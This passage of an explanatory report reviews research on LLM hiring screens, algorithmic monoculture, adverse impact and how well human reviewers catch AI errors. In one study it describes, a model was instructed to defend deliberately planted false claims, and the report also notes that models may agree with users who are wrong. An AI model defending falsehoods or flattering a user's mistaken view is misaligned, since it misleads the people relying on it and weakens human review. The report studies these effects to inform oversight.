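| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |

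The two Llama models fail in different ways. In 94% of the pairs that Llama 3.3 70B got wrong, it declined to choose, so a recruiter could still look at both résumés. When Llama 3.1 8B was wrong, it usually picked the weaker candidate, and it picked a winner between equally qualified candidates more than 80% of the time. An employer that requires every model to rank candidates loses the protection that declining provides.

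These scores are probably optimistic. Accuracy fell by an average of 9 percentage points on real résumés from an online forum. The test also measures agreement with the job description, which may be a poor guide to who would do the job well. Newer models are now available, but the small models did worst in the test, and a business that screens thousands of applications has a reason to use a small, cheap one.

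### Adverse impact and the four-fifths rule

Adverse impact is a substantially lower selection rate for one group. US practice judges it by comparing outcomes, so it can pick up bias that a change of name would miss. The first step is to divide the group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{s_g}{s_h}$$

Here $s_g$ is the share of the group's applicants who pass and $s_h$ is the share for the most selected group. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 counts as a substantial gap. The gap must also be statistically significant, meaning too large to be a likely result of chance. The usual test is

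$$z = \frac{s_h - s_g}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_h}+\frac{1}{n_g}\right)}}$$

where $n_h$ and $n_g$ are the numbers of applicants and $\hat{p}$ is the selection rate of both groups together. A value of at least 1.96 counts as significant.

Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for an analyst job, and 40 of the Black applicants and 60 of the white applicants pass. The ratio of the pass rates is 0.67 and $z$ is about 2.8, so the job shows adverse impact. With the same rates but only 20 applicants in each group, $z$ would be about 1.3, and the employer could not rule out chance.

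Now suppose the same employer also has a warehouse job, where 80 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 white applicants pass. If the employer combines the results for both jobs, each group passes at 60% and the ratio is 1. The combined figures hide the adverse impact on Black applicants for the analyst job.

Adverse impact can prompt an investigation but does not by itself prove that an employer broke the law, because the employer may show that its selection method is job-related. The rule's future is also uncertain, because a 2025 executive order put this kind of liability under scrutiny (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*).

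### Bias hidden in a vendor's total

Bommasani and colleagues found the same masking effect in the records of pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for employers. Their data cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The screening programs were classifiers that scored how people played online games, not LLMs. The results therefore show what can happen when many employers share a vendor, but they don't measure how LLMs treat résumés.

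Applicants played 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and anyone below 0.5 received "do not recommend". On average, 58.2% of applicants for a position passed. The researchers could not see the employers' final decisions, but they treated a "do not recommend" as a rejection, because the average position had about 2,400 applications and recruiters could not have read them all.

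Across all applications from people who gave their race, 52.5% of those from Black applicants passed, compared with 58.3% of those from white applicants. The ratio of these pass rates is 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold. Webster recounts that researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported a ratio of 0.93 between Black and white candidates.

Among individual positions, however, 136 of the 772 with enough data on Black applicants (17.6%) showed adverse impact against them. Testing hundreds of positions will turn up some gaps by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues applied a statistical correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. After this correction, 82 positions (10.6%) remained, and 30.7% of Black applicants had applied to at least one of them. If Black applicants to these positions had passed at the same rate as the group with the highest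 pass rate, 11,513 more of their applications would have received a recommendation.

Asian applicants faced adverse impact in 5.3% of the positions with enough data, with a shortfall of 29,320 applications. About 60% of all applicants did not state their race, so the true numbers could be higher.

Pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. The games contained no names or résumés, so an audit that changed only names would have found nothing. A ratio calculated for the vendor as a whole would also have missed the problem, yet the guidance for New York City's law on hiring algorithms appears to let vendors merge data from several employers to calculate one. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring adverse impact for each position.

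### Rejection by every employer

In the pymetrics data, 10% of people who applied to four positions were not recommended for any of them. Among those who applied to ten, the figure was 4%.

To judge whether these figures are high, Bommasani and colleagues calculated what would happen if the decisions were independent. For each person, they multiplied together the rejection rates of the positions that person had applied to. The observed rate of rejection from every position was higher than this baseline for every number of applications. By a rough calculation using the average rejection rate of 41.8%, independent decisions would reject about 3% of people from all four positions and fewer than 2 in 10,000 from all ten.

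Only 522 people made exactly ten applications, so the 4% represents about 21 people. The evidence is much stronger for smaller numbers of applications, since more than 500,000 people applied at least twice. People who find a job also stop applying, so those who make ten applications may include more people whom the models had already turned down. That would raise the observed rate even if every decision were independent.

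A simulation in the same study avoids this problem. The researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, whether or not they had applied for those jobs. Every applicant passed at least 52. But when the researchers drew models at random from those each applicant might plausibly have encountered, it took 25 models to bring the share of applicants rejected by every model drawn below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

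The correlation arose because people could take the games only once every 330 days, and a poor result stayed with them through every application in that period. In addition, 42 models served more than one company, so an applicant who failed one of them at one company would automatically fail it at the others.

It is less clear how much of the excess comes from sharing a vendor, because some applicants are stronger than others and even employers who work separately should agree to some extent. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. However, the experimenters had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to reject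 the same people. With real applicants and separate employers, the share would probably fall somewhere between the two cases. The pymetrics records contain no measure of how good the applicants were, so they can't show how many of the people rejected everywhere deserved a job.

### Do different LLMs make the same mistakes?

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Employers could try to avoid it by buying LLMs from different companies.

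In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether different models make the same mistakes. Across 71 models answering multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each, two models that both erred picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time expected by chance. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

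The researchers also had 20 LLMs from five companies rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the combinations themselves. They defined a model's error as the difference between its rating and theirs. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. This figure may be too high, because an inaccurate human rating makes all the models appear to share the same error. This problem affects the multiple-choice results less, since those questions have agreed answers.

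Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen LLM, around 20% got none. If all the firms used one LLM with the same job description, 75% would get none, because every firm would interview the same people. Using different models instead of one therefore helps a lot, but still leaves many people without an interview. Some of them may have been poor candidates.

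Bone and colleagues studied which groups are more likely to be rejected by nearly every model. They created 760 pairs of realistic candidates for 76 occupations and asked each of ten models which candidate in a pair to call back. They varied one candidate's apparent race, gender and age in eight combinations, and repeated each choice 20 times. They counted a candidate as excluded when at least nine of the models chose them less than half the time. If the models decided independently and each rejected half the candidates, about 1% of candidates would be excluded.

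The share of candidates in this position rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it. Most of the increase came from closer agreement about skills, degrees and job histories. In a simple statistical comparison, measures of how well candidates matched the job explained 9.3% of the variation in the models' choices before post-training and 16.5% after. Models that are better at identifying the weaker candidate can therefore increase exclusion, because they will all reject the same person.

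Age bias made the exclusion unequal. Post-training lowered callback rates for older candidates by an average of 3.6 percentage points, with declines in eight of the ten models. Of candidates over 40, 20.1% were excluded, compared with 14.5% of younger ones. Black candidates and women tended to do slightly better than white candidates and men. A test of any one model might show only a modest age gap, but an older applicant who meets a similar gap at every employer has fewer employers left that are likely to call back.

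This result would pass the four-fifths rule. Older candidates were almost 40% more likely to be excluded, but 79.9% of them and 85.5% of younger candidates avoided exclusion, a ratio of 0.93. The ten models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and they chose from short structured profiles instead of full résumés. All ten received the same instructions, whereas real employers write their own prompts and might disagree more.

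### The dispute over monoculture

Philosophers and computer scientists have argued that monoculture wrongs people by shutting them out of work altogether. Kathleen Creel, who also worked on the pymetrics study, has developed this argument with several colleagues. An applicant rejected by one firm normally has a fresh chance at the next, but not if the next firm uses the same algorithm.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that this confuses how applicants are ranked with whether they get a job. Suppose 100 people compete for 90 jobs. Whether firms share an algorithm or use 90 different ones, 90 people will be hired and 10 will not. Under a shared ranking, the first firm's favourite takes its job and the runner-up becomes the favourite at the next firm, so people rejected by the first firm can still be hired elsewhere.

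Monoculture may still change who misses out. Hedden and Raghavan point out that an applicant can miss out even if no algorithm ranks them last. An applicant whom every firm ranks second gets no job if each firm has a different favourite. A shared algorithm is therefore not necessarily more dangerous for a group than 90 separate ones, even though it seems likelier that one algorithm is biased against the group than that all 90 are. If the rankings are effectively random, any given group is equally likely to be left without work under either system.

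The market simulation by Kim and colleagues supports part of this argument. They gave 30 firms one job each and let 60 applicants choose among the offers they received. When the firms shared one LLM, the number of jobs did not fall, and the people who were hired got jobs at firms they liked better, because the top candidates received many offers and could choose. Applying widely also helped less. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with about seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random. Hedden and Raghavan see some merit in this, since wealthier people can often afford to send more applications.

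But the researchers fixed the number of jobs in this simulation. Each pymetrics model instead passed everyone above a set score. An employer that received too few recommendations might have lowered its standard, looked elsewhere or left the job empty, and the data do not show which. The study therefore shows that more people failed every screen they faced than chance would predict, but it doesn't establish that monoculture left more people unemployed.

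Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that passing a screen is worth much to someone who doesn't get the job. But the screen matters for human oversight, because a recruiter who sees only the recommended applicants can't notice that the model wrongly rejected someone. When several employers use similar models, the recruiters at all of them may miss the same person. Even a recruiter who sees the rejected applicants may not help, since people often follow biased recommendations.

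The assumption that rankings are random fits the evidence less well. The post-trained models that Bone and colleagues tested leaned in the same direction on age, so the people they excluded were not a random selection. This supports the worry about unequal exclusion but weakens the case for using different models as a remedy. Ten models that shared a bias against older applicants would disadvantage them even if every employer used a different one. Hedden and Raghavan themselves observe that algorithms trained on overlapping data are likely to make correlated errors, which reduces the benefit of using many algorithms.

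Monoculture could also make exclusion last longer, with the same people rejected year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and experience. The pymetrics system reused a person's game results for 330 days, and during that time it did not take such changes into account. An LLM that reads an up-to-date résumé would have the new information, but it might give it too little weight.

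Hedden and Raghavan are most concerned that a shared algorithm may learn less over time. If every employer follows the same ranking, nobody finds out how the people near the bottom would have performed, and an early mistake about them can persist. In their simulations, separate groups that each learned from their own experience were more likely, taken together, to identify the better of two options than one group that shared everything. Firms could combine several algorithms into one ranking to use different information, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt this is always practical.

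Monoculture can make bias easier to find. Bommasani and colleagues could compare outcomes across 156 employers because one vendor held the records and agreed to share them. If each employer had used its own system, ten employers that rejected the same applicant would have held ten separate records, and no one could have connected them.

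## How often do reviewers catch a model's errors?

In experiments, people have caught between about a fifth and well over half of a model's wrong answers. They catch the most errors on tasks they could have done well without the model. They seem to correct bias poorly, which is a problem for employers that rely on recruiters to correct a model that favours one group.

### How the experiments work

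An insurer can't calculate a catch rate from its own records, because nobody has marked which drafts were wrong. Experimenters avoid this problem by using questions with known answers and making the model's advice wrong on some of them. They then randomly assign people to see correct advice, wrong advice or, in the better designs, no advice. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the advice caused the difference.

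Researchers can then count both the catch rate and the false override rate. A firm can more easily count how often its reviewers agree with the model, but that figure measures neither. Suppose 10 of 100 drafts are wrong. One handler changes exactly those 10. Another changes 10 good drafts and approves all the bad ones. Both agree with the model 90% of the time, yet the first has a catch rate of 100% and the second has a catch rate of zero. If $e$ is the share of outputs that are wrong, $c$ the catch rate and $f$ the false override rate, and reviewers correct every error they reject, then

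$$\text{agreement} = (1-e)(1-f) + e(1-c)$$

Even a firm that knew $e$ could not calculate both $c$ and $f$ from one agreement figure. Either rate can also change without the other. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several prompts meant to make people think before accepting a model's plan and draft. People who saw "what if" questions over-relied the most, and people who saw no prompts under-relied the most.

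In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments in which 1,372 people solved puzzles that tempt people towards an obvious but wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI assistant that was right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the experiment described in Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, 359 participants followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. They therefore overrode correct advice about 7% of the time and caught wrong advice at most 20% of the time.

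Kyle Orland reports in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* that, across all three experiments, people accepted 73.2% of the faulty answers and overruled 19.7%. In the other 7%, people presumably rejected the assistant's answer but still got the puzzle wrong, so the catch rate may be lower than the rejection rate.

As section 1 explained, review reduces errors only when $ce > f(1-e)$. With a catch rate of 20% and a false override rate of 7%, the model would have to be wrong in more than about a quarter of cases for review to help. Few businesses would knowingly use such a model. But these participants chose when to ask for help, so they probably asked most often about puzzles they couldn't solve. A reviewer who knows the work should do better.

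### Do people correct a biased recommendation?

Most companies have a person look at applicants before rejecting them; only 21% in a 2024 Resume Builder survey did not. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites that survey and tests whether such a person would correct a model that preferred one race.

The 528 participants completed 1,526 screening scenarios for 16 jobs. Half the jobs were high-status, such as construction manager, and half were low-status, such as housekeeper. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five men's résumés and pick three of the men to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, as indicated by their names and their memberships of student and cultural associations. Earlier raters had judged these four men's work histories similar in quality. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so anyone who avoided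 him had to pick two people from one group and one from the other.

The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its bias. Each participant saw four of six conditions. In one, participants received no recommendations, and in another, the AI recommended one white and one non-white candidate. For the moderate bias, the researchers ranked résumés with three real language models and copied the average preference, which favoured white candidates for both kinds of job. Another condition reversed this bias. In the two severe-bias conditions, the AI recommended every candidate from one group and none from the other, which either matched or contradicted common stereotypes about race and status.

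| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI favoured white candidates | High-status jobs: people did | Low-status jobs: AI favoured white candidates | Low-status jobs: people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate, copied from real models | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate, reversed | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe, matching stereotypes | 100% | 90% | 0% | 14% |
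| Severe, against stereotypes | 0% | 9% | 100% | 85% |

Without AI, people chose mostly white and mostly non-white sets of candidates about equally often. With moderately biased recommendations, their choices were so close to the AI's that the differences could be due to chance. People measurably resisted only severe bias, and even then about 90% of their choices for high-status jobs favoured the group the AI favoured.

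These percentages aren't catch rates, because the four candidates were about equally good and no single choice was a mistake. The bias appears only across many choices. The share of people who switched is a rough equivalent. For high-status jobs, 51% of choices favoured non-white candidates when there were no recommendations, but only 10% did when the AI's recommendations were severely biased towards white candidates. If the AI's advice pushed nobody the other way, about four-fifths of the people who would have favoured non-white candidates changed their choice. In the other severe conditions, the share was between two-thirds and four-fifths.

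Some participants took an implicit association test before screening. This test, which some employers use in training on unconscious bias, times how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories, here race and social status. When these participants then screened candidates, their preference for those who went against the stereotype, such as Black candidates for high-status jobs, was up to 13% higher.

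This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Taking the test first had a statistically significant effect on the overall pattern between high- and low-status jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The change was also in which candidates people preferred across all the conditions, so it doesn't show that people became less willing to follow the AI.

The participants were American adults recruited through the site Prolific, who received $8.65 for about 25 minutes and had no stake in the hire. About 39% had a little experience of hiring or managing people, but this did not noticeably change the results. Wilson and colleagues set the four-minute limit to allow about a minute for each qualified candidate, reflecting the time pressure on real recruiters. A recruiter who had more time, or who would have to work with the new employee, might resist the model more.

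The researchers also excluded 345 of the original 2,300 trials because the participant had picked the unqualified candidate. That is sensible in an experiment, but in a workplace, inattentive reviewers still affect the results. The researchers excluded another 429 trials because of a mistake in how often the simulated AI had recommended each group.

### Doctors with flawed advice

A diagnosis has a right answer, so a medical trial can come closer to measuring the true share of errors that reviewers catch. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult correct recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, while the other half could consult recommendations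 with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Using the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

Three doctors who didn't know which group each answer came from scored the answers on both reasoning and diagnosis. The average score was 84.9% with correct advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. In the preprint, the gap after statistical adjustment was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 20 points. The participating doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with correct advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

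These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the doctors with flawed advice named the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with errors. That is far better than the puzzle solvers did, but it isn't a catch rate, because some doctors never looked at the wrong advice. Training didn't prevent the loss. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 physicians, tests a nudge as a remedy for the same problem.

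The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, treats a bigger gap in scores as a sign of stronger automation bias. But a doctor who read the same mistake in a colleague's note might also go wrong, so the gap could reflect the effect of wrong information from any source.

The trial can't rule this out, because it compared only correct and flawed advice from the same model. Testing it would require a third group that received the same errors from a human colleague. If doctors followed the model's errors more often than the colleague's, the difference would be automation bias. If they followed both equally often, the errors would explain the lower scores, whatever their source. The trial would also need a group with no advice, because correct advice probably raised doctors' scores, and part of the 14-point gap may come from that help rather than from harm done by the errors.

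The remedy depends on why reviewers miss errors. Warning staff about AI might help if they defer to machines in particular, but staff who accept any plausible statement in a file need separate evidence to check it against. The reason hardly matters to an insurer that wants to know how many bad letters go out.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) compared people with and without access to AI advice, on questions chosen because the advice was wrong. Those with access were right only about a third as often but were nearly twice as confident, and they almost stopped saying "I don't know". So wrong advice can leave people worse off than no advice, though this comparison doesn't show whether a human adviser's errors would do the same.

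The drop in "I don't know" answers is a bad sign for review, because a claims handler who doesn't notice that she is unsure won't know to pass the file to a specialist. Rewarding accuracy and penalising errors made people follow the AI's advice less and admit doubt more often, though still much less often than people without AI.

Wrong advice from a model doesn't always make people less accurate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, the kind a business might send to a person. The model got 76 of them wrong. Seeing its two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could have been chance. People still adopted the model's wrong answers more than half the time.

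These results are compatible because people can do badly on hard questions even without help. Counting the wrong answers that people accept shows how many errors get past them, but researchers need a comparison with people who had no advice to tell how many of those errors the advice caused.

### Anchoring and fluency

Anchoring is people's tendency to keep their judgement close to the first answer they see. The claims handler is at risk of it because she sees the draft before she has read the file. In the study of low-confidence questions, some participants instead answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers, and their results did not show the same lopsided benefit. Marcoccia and colleagues found that people became much less willing to suspend judgement whether they asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested.

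Both findings fit anchoring, but they also fit a simpler explanation: people took the model's answer as good evidence. These explanations are easier to separate among people who thought little of the advice. Among participants in the hiring experiment who rated the recommendations as poor, severe bias towards non-white candidates still made a white majority 44.6% less likely for high-status jobs than without AI. That is hard to explain as a reasoned response to good evidence, and it suggests that asking reviewers whether they trust a model may reveal little about whether they follow it. However, participants gave the ratings after the screening, and Wilson and colleagues present this analysis as exploratory.

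Fluency is another common explanation, since people may take well-written text as a sign that its content is right. NEJM Clinician calls the doctors' problem a "fluency trap". The trial can't confirm this, because both groups received advice in ChatGPT's style. To isolate the effect of fluency, researchers would have to compare how people respond to the same wrong advice in polished and clumsy prose.

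The hiring experiment suggests that people can over-rely heavily on a model even without fluent prose. Participants saw simple recommendations to interview or not, with no persuasive text, and still followed them closely. Fluent argument may add to the effect when people have no firm view of their own. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), assistants argued for true or false answers in conversations that averaged just over a minute, and they could persuade people of false ones. The final questions tested this, and participants' initial confidence on them averaged only 21%.

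### Signs of over-reliance in people's behaviour

If over-reliance showed in how people work, a firm might notice it before errors reached a customer. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 people working with an LLM. Participants ranked items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted 11 errors in the model's account of the article and 20 in its travel advice, and instructed the model to defend them.

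For the article and trip tasks, the study measured over-reliance as the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's finished work. Subtracting this share from one gives roughly the catch rate, but overstates it, because a participant who leaves a false ticket price out of her itinerary gets credit even if she never noticed it was wrong. For the ranking task, the study compared each participant's results with and without the model.

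On the trip task, the people who over-relied most on the model copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who over-relied least pasted one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted. They also spent time at the start reading the task. Several said they had an outline or an idea in mind before they used the model's text, so they had something to compare it with.

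In the ranking task, heavy reliers went back to the model's answer for each item, while light reliers read the answer and then ranked the items themselves. When summarising the article, heavy reliers skimmed and pasted long sections near the end, while light reliers edited particular passages.

Some heavy reliers paused and asked the model a follow-up question before they accepted its error. Since the model had instructions to defend its errors, the question could only bring more support for the wrong answer. A model without those instructions may back down when a user challenges it, but it may also agree with a user who is wrong, as section 1 described, so asking the model again isn't an independent check in either case.

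These signs aren't ready for use in monitoring staff. The hesitation pattern is based on nine people, and each pattern appeared in only one or two of the tasks. Participants came from two universities and averaged 22 years old. People who knew more about a subject may also have read more carefully and spotted more errors, in which case making others read carefully would help less than the results suggest.

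Seeing a model make mistakes does make people use it less. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which earned them 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

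If the tool had kept the same success rate, a try would have been worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants may have had good reason to bid low, because they had to write their own instructions for the tool and might have doubted their skill. Still, the people who saw the best version seem to have undervalued it most, which suggests under-reliance.

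Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because failing at an easy task is more surprising. But the bids to use the tool were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. Seeing a model fail at something simple may therefore not make a reviewer any warier than seeing another mistake. However, the experiment measured willingness to use the tool and didn't ask anyone to find errors.

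### When people improve on the model

A business also needs to know whether a person and a model together do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the claims handler does.

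People with AI did better than people alone, with a Hedges' $g$ (the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.64. But people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, with a $g$ of −0.23. The second comparison is slightly unfair to people with AI, because the better performer in a small sample may owe some of its lead to luck.

The average combines two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both ($g$ = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse ($g$ = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same screen and equally accurate AI on different tasks.

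| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The AI was wrong 27% of the time on both tasks. On the bird task, only 10% of final answers were wrong, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and more if they also made some correct answers wrong. On the hotel review task, 31% of final answers were wrong, so people must have made at least 5% of the AI's correct answers wrong, and more if they corrected any of its errors.

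Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a reviewer's changes are more likely to lower accuracy once the model outperforms her, although a firm may still want a human reviewer for legal or ethical reasons.

The gap seemed to be closing for a time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall gain or loss. *AutoAnalysis*, the 2026 follow-up by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, covers only generative AI and draws on almost entirely different studies. Its October 2026 version combines 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.53), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI ($g$ = −0.35).

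Only 171 of those results allow the second comparison, because most experiments didn't measure the AI alone. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each of three stages, and a second agent from another model family checked more. They acknowledge that different model families may make similar errors, which would make the second agent a weaker check.

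The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that set in advance which parts of a task people and the AI would each handle, too few for a firm conclusion. The newer analysis links some division of labour with better performance, compared both with people alone and with whichever of people or AI did better alone. This is a correlation across studies that differ in many other ways.

Feedback may help too. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 had told participants the correct answers as they went along. These studies tended to show a small gain over the better of the human or the AI alone, and the others a small loss, though both estimates were uncertain. The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its advice, where $g$ was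 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Explanations may be useful mainly when people can learn whether to trust them.

None of those studies randomly assigned some people to receive feedback and others not. Shaw and Nave's third experiment comes close. It gave half of its 450 participants a 20-cent bonus for each correct answer and told them immediately whether each answer was right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, this raised the rejection rate for faulty advice from 20% to 42%. Because participants got the money and the feedback together, the experiment can't show which one helped. Shaw and Nave also found that faulty advice lowered accuracy even with both. A claims handler would get less feedback than these participants, because she would usually hear about a mistake only when a customer appealed, and customers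 don't appeal payments they shouldn't have received.

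## Why does review weaken as volume and automation grow?

A claims handler who reviews 50 drafts in an eight-hour day has 9.6 minutes for each, but only about 58 seconds if she has to review 500, even without breaks. A more accurate model only partly solves this, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Constant checking may also tire reviewers and weaken the skills they need, though the evidence for these effects is weaker.

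### Less time for each case

In 58 seconds, a handler reading at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute can read a 230-word letter once. That leaves no time to open the policy or the plumber's note, so the handler would find a wrong excess or a missing remark only by luck.

The reviewer probably won't divide her day evenly among the drafts. Suppose a full check takes 9.6 minutes and catches 80% of errors, while a glance takes 30 seconds and catches 20%. With 500 drafts a day, she has time for about 25 full checks and 475 glances, and her catch rate falls to 23%. If 5% of drafts are wrong, she missed an average of half an error a day when she had 50 drafts and could fully check each one. With ten times as many drafts, she misses about 19, almost 40 times as many.

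These numbers are invented, but uncaught errors will grow faster than volume whenever the catch rate falls and the model's error rate stays the same. The insurer could keep the full check by employing ten handlers, but that would use up much of what it saved by adopting the model.

### Why people miss rare errors

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer find it in very few of the images they read. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether this rarity causes misses. The researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 hospital radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months, so the share of images with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the images showed cancer,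 and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers the group had missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible.

The two settings differed in more than the rarity of cancer. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, which would have reduced the effect they found. But people may concentrate harder when they know a researcher is scoring them. An experiment that varied only the rarity of cancer would be hard to run, because radiologists would notice if half their patients had it.

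Signal detection theory explains how rarity can cause misses. Suppose the handler gets an impression of how suspicious each draft looks. Her impressions of correct drafts follow a bell curve, and her impressions of wrong ones follow a second curve whose average is $d$ standard deviations higher. She rejects any draft above some threshold. A high threshold spares more good drafts but lets more errors through. If both mistakes cost the same, the threshold that minimises their total is

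$$t = \frac{d}{2} + \frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

where $e$ is the share of drafts that are wrong and $t$ is measured from the average for correct drafts. With $d = 2$, a handler who used the best threshold would get these results:

| Share of drafts that are wrong | Catch rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

Her ability to tell good drafts from bad is the same in every row. She catches a smaller share of errors when errors are rare because a suspicious-looking draft is then more likely to be a false alarm, so she needs stronger evidence before changing it. That is sensible if a missed error and a needless change do equal harm. But if missing a wrongful refusal did as much harm as 19 needless changes, the best threshold at a 5% error rate would be the one in the first row, and she should catch 84% of errors. A reviewer who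 considers only how rare errors are, and not how much harm they do, will miss too many serious ones.

Experiments on visual search fit this explanation. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before reporting one (Hedges' $g$ = 1.80), but their ability to recognise one did not change consistently. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not reliably differ from novices. The average effect may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and the researchers could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible results.

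The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Claims handlers seldom get such feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the problem for them. Caruso and colleagues also describe sorting tasks without feedback in which people instead began to count milder cases as examples of the rare thing. A handler who rarely sees a serious error might similarly start to rewrite harmless phrases, which would raise her false override rate. Searching an image differs from comparing a letter with a policy, so the size of the effect in document review is unknown.

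Adding a second reviewer may help less than expected. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns that people who label training data can develop correlated errors if they all see the same low rate of positives. Similarly, two handlers who review the same mostly correct drafts could both become reluctant to object.

Fewer errors can reach customers even when the catch rate falls, if the model improves enough. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and the handler catches 80% of its errors, 2% of letters go out wrong. If a better model is wrong 1% of the time and she catches only half of its errors, 0.5% go out wrong, although she now catches far fewer errors per letter. But if the insurer responds to the better model by sending her 500 drafts a day instead of 50, the number of wrong letters rises from 1 a day to 2.5.

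### Bainbridge's ironies

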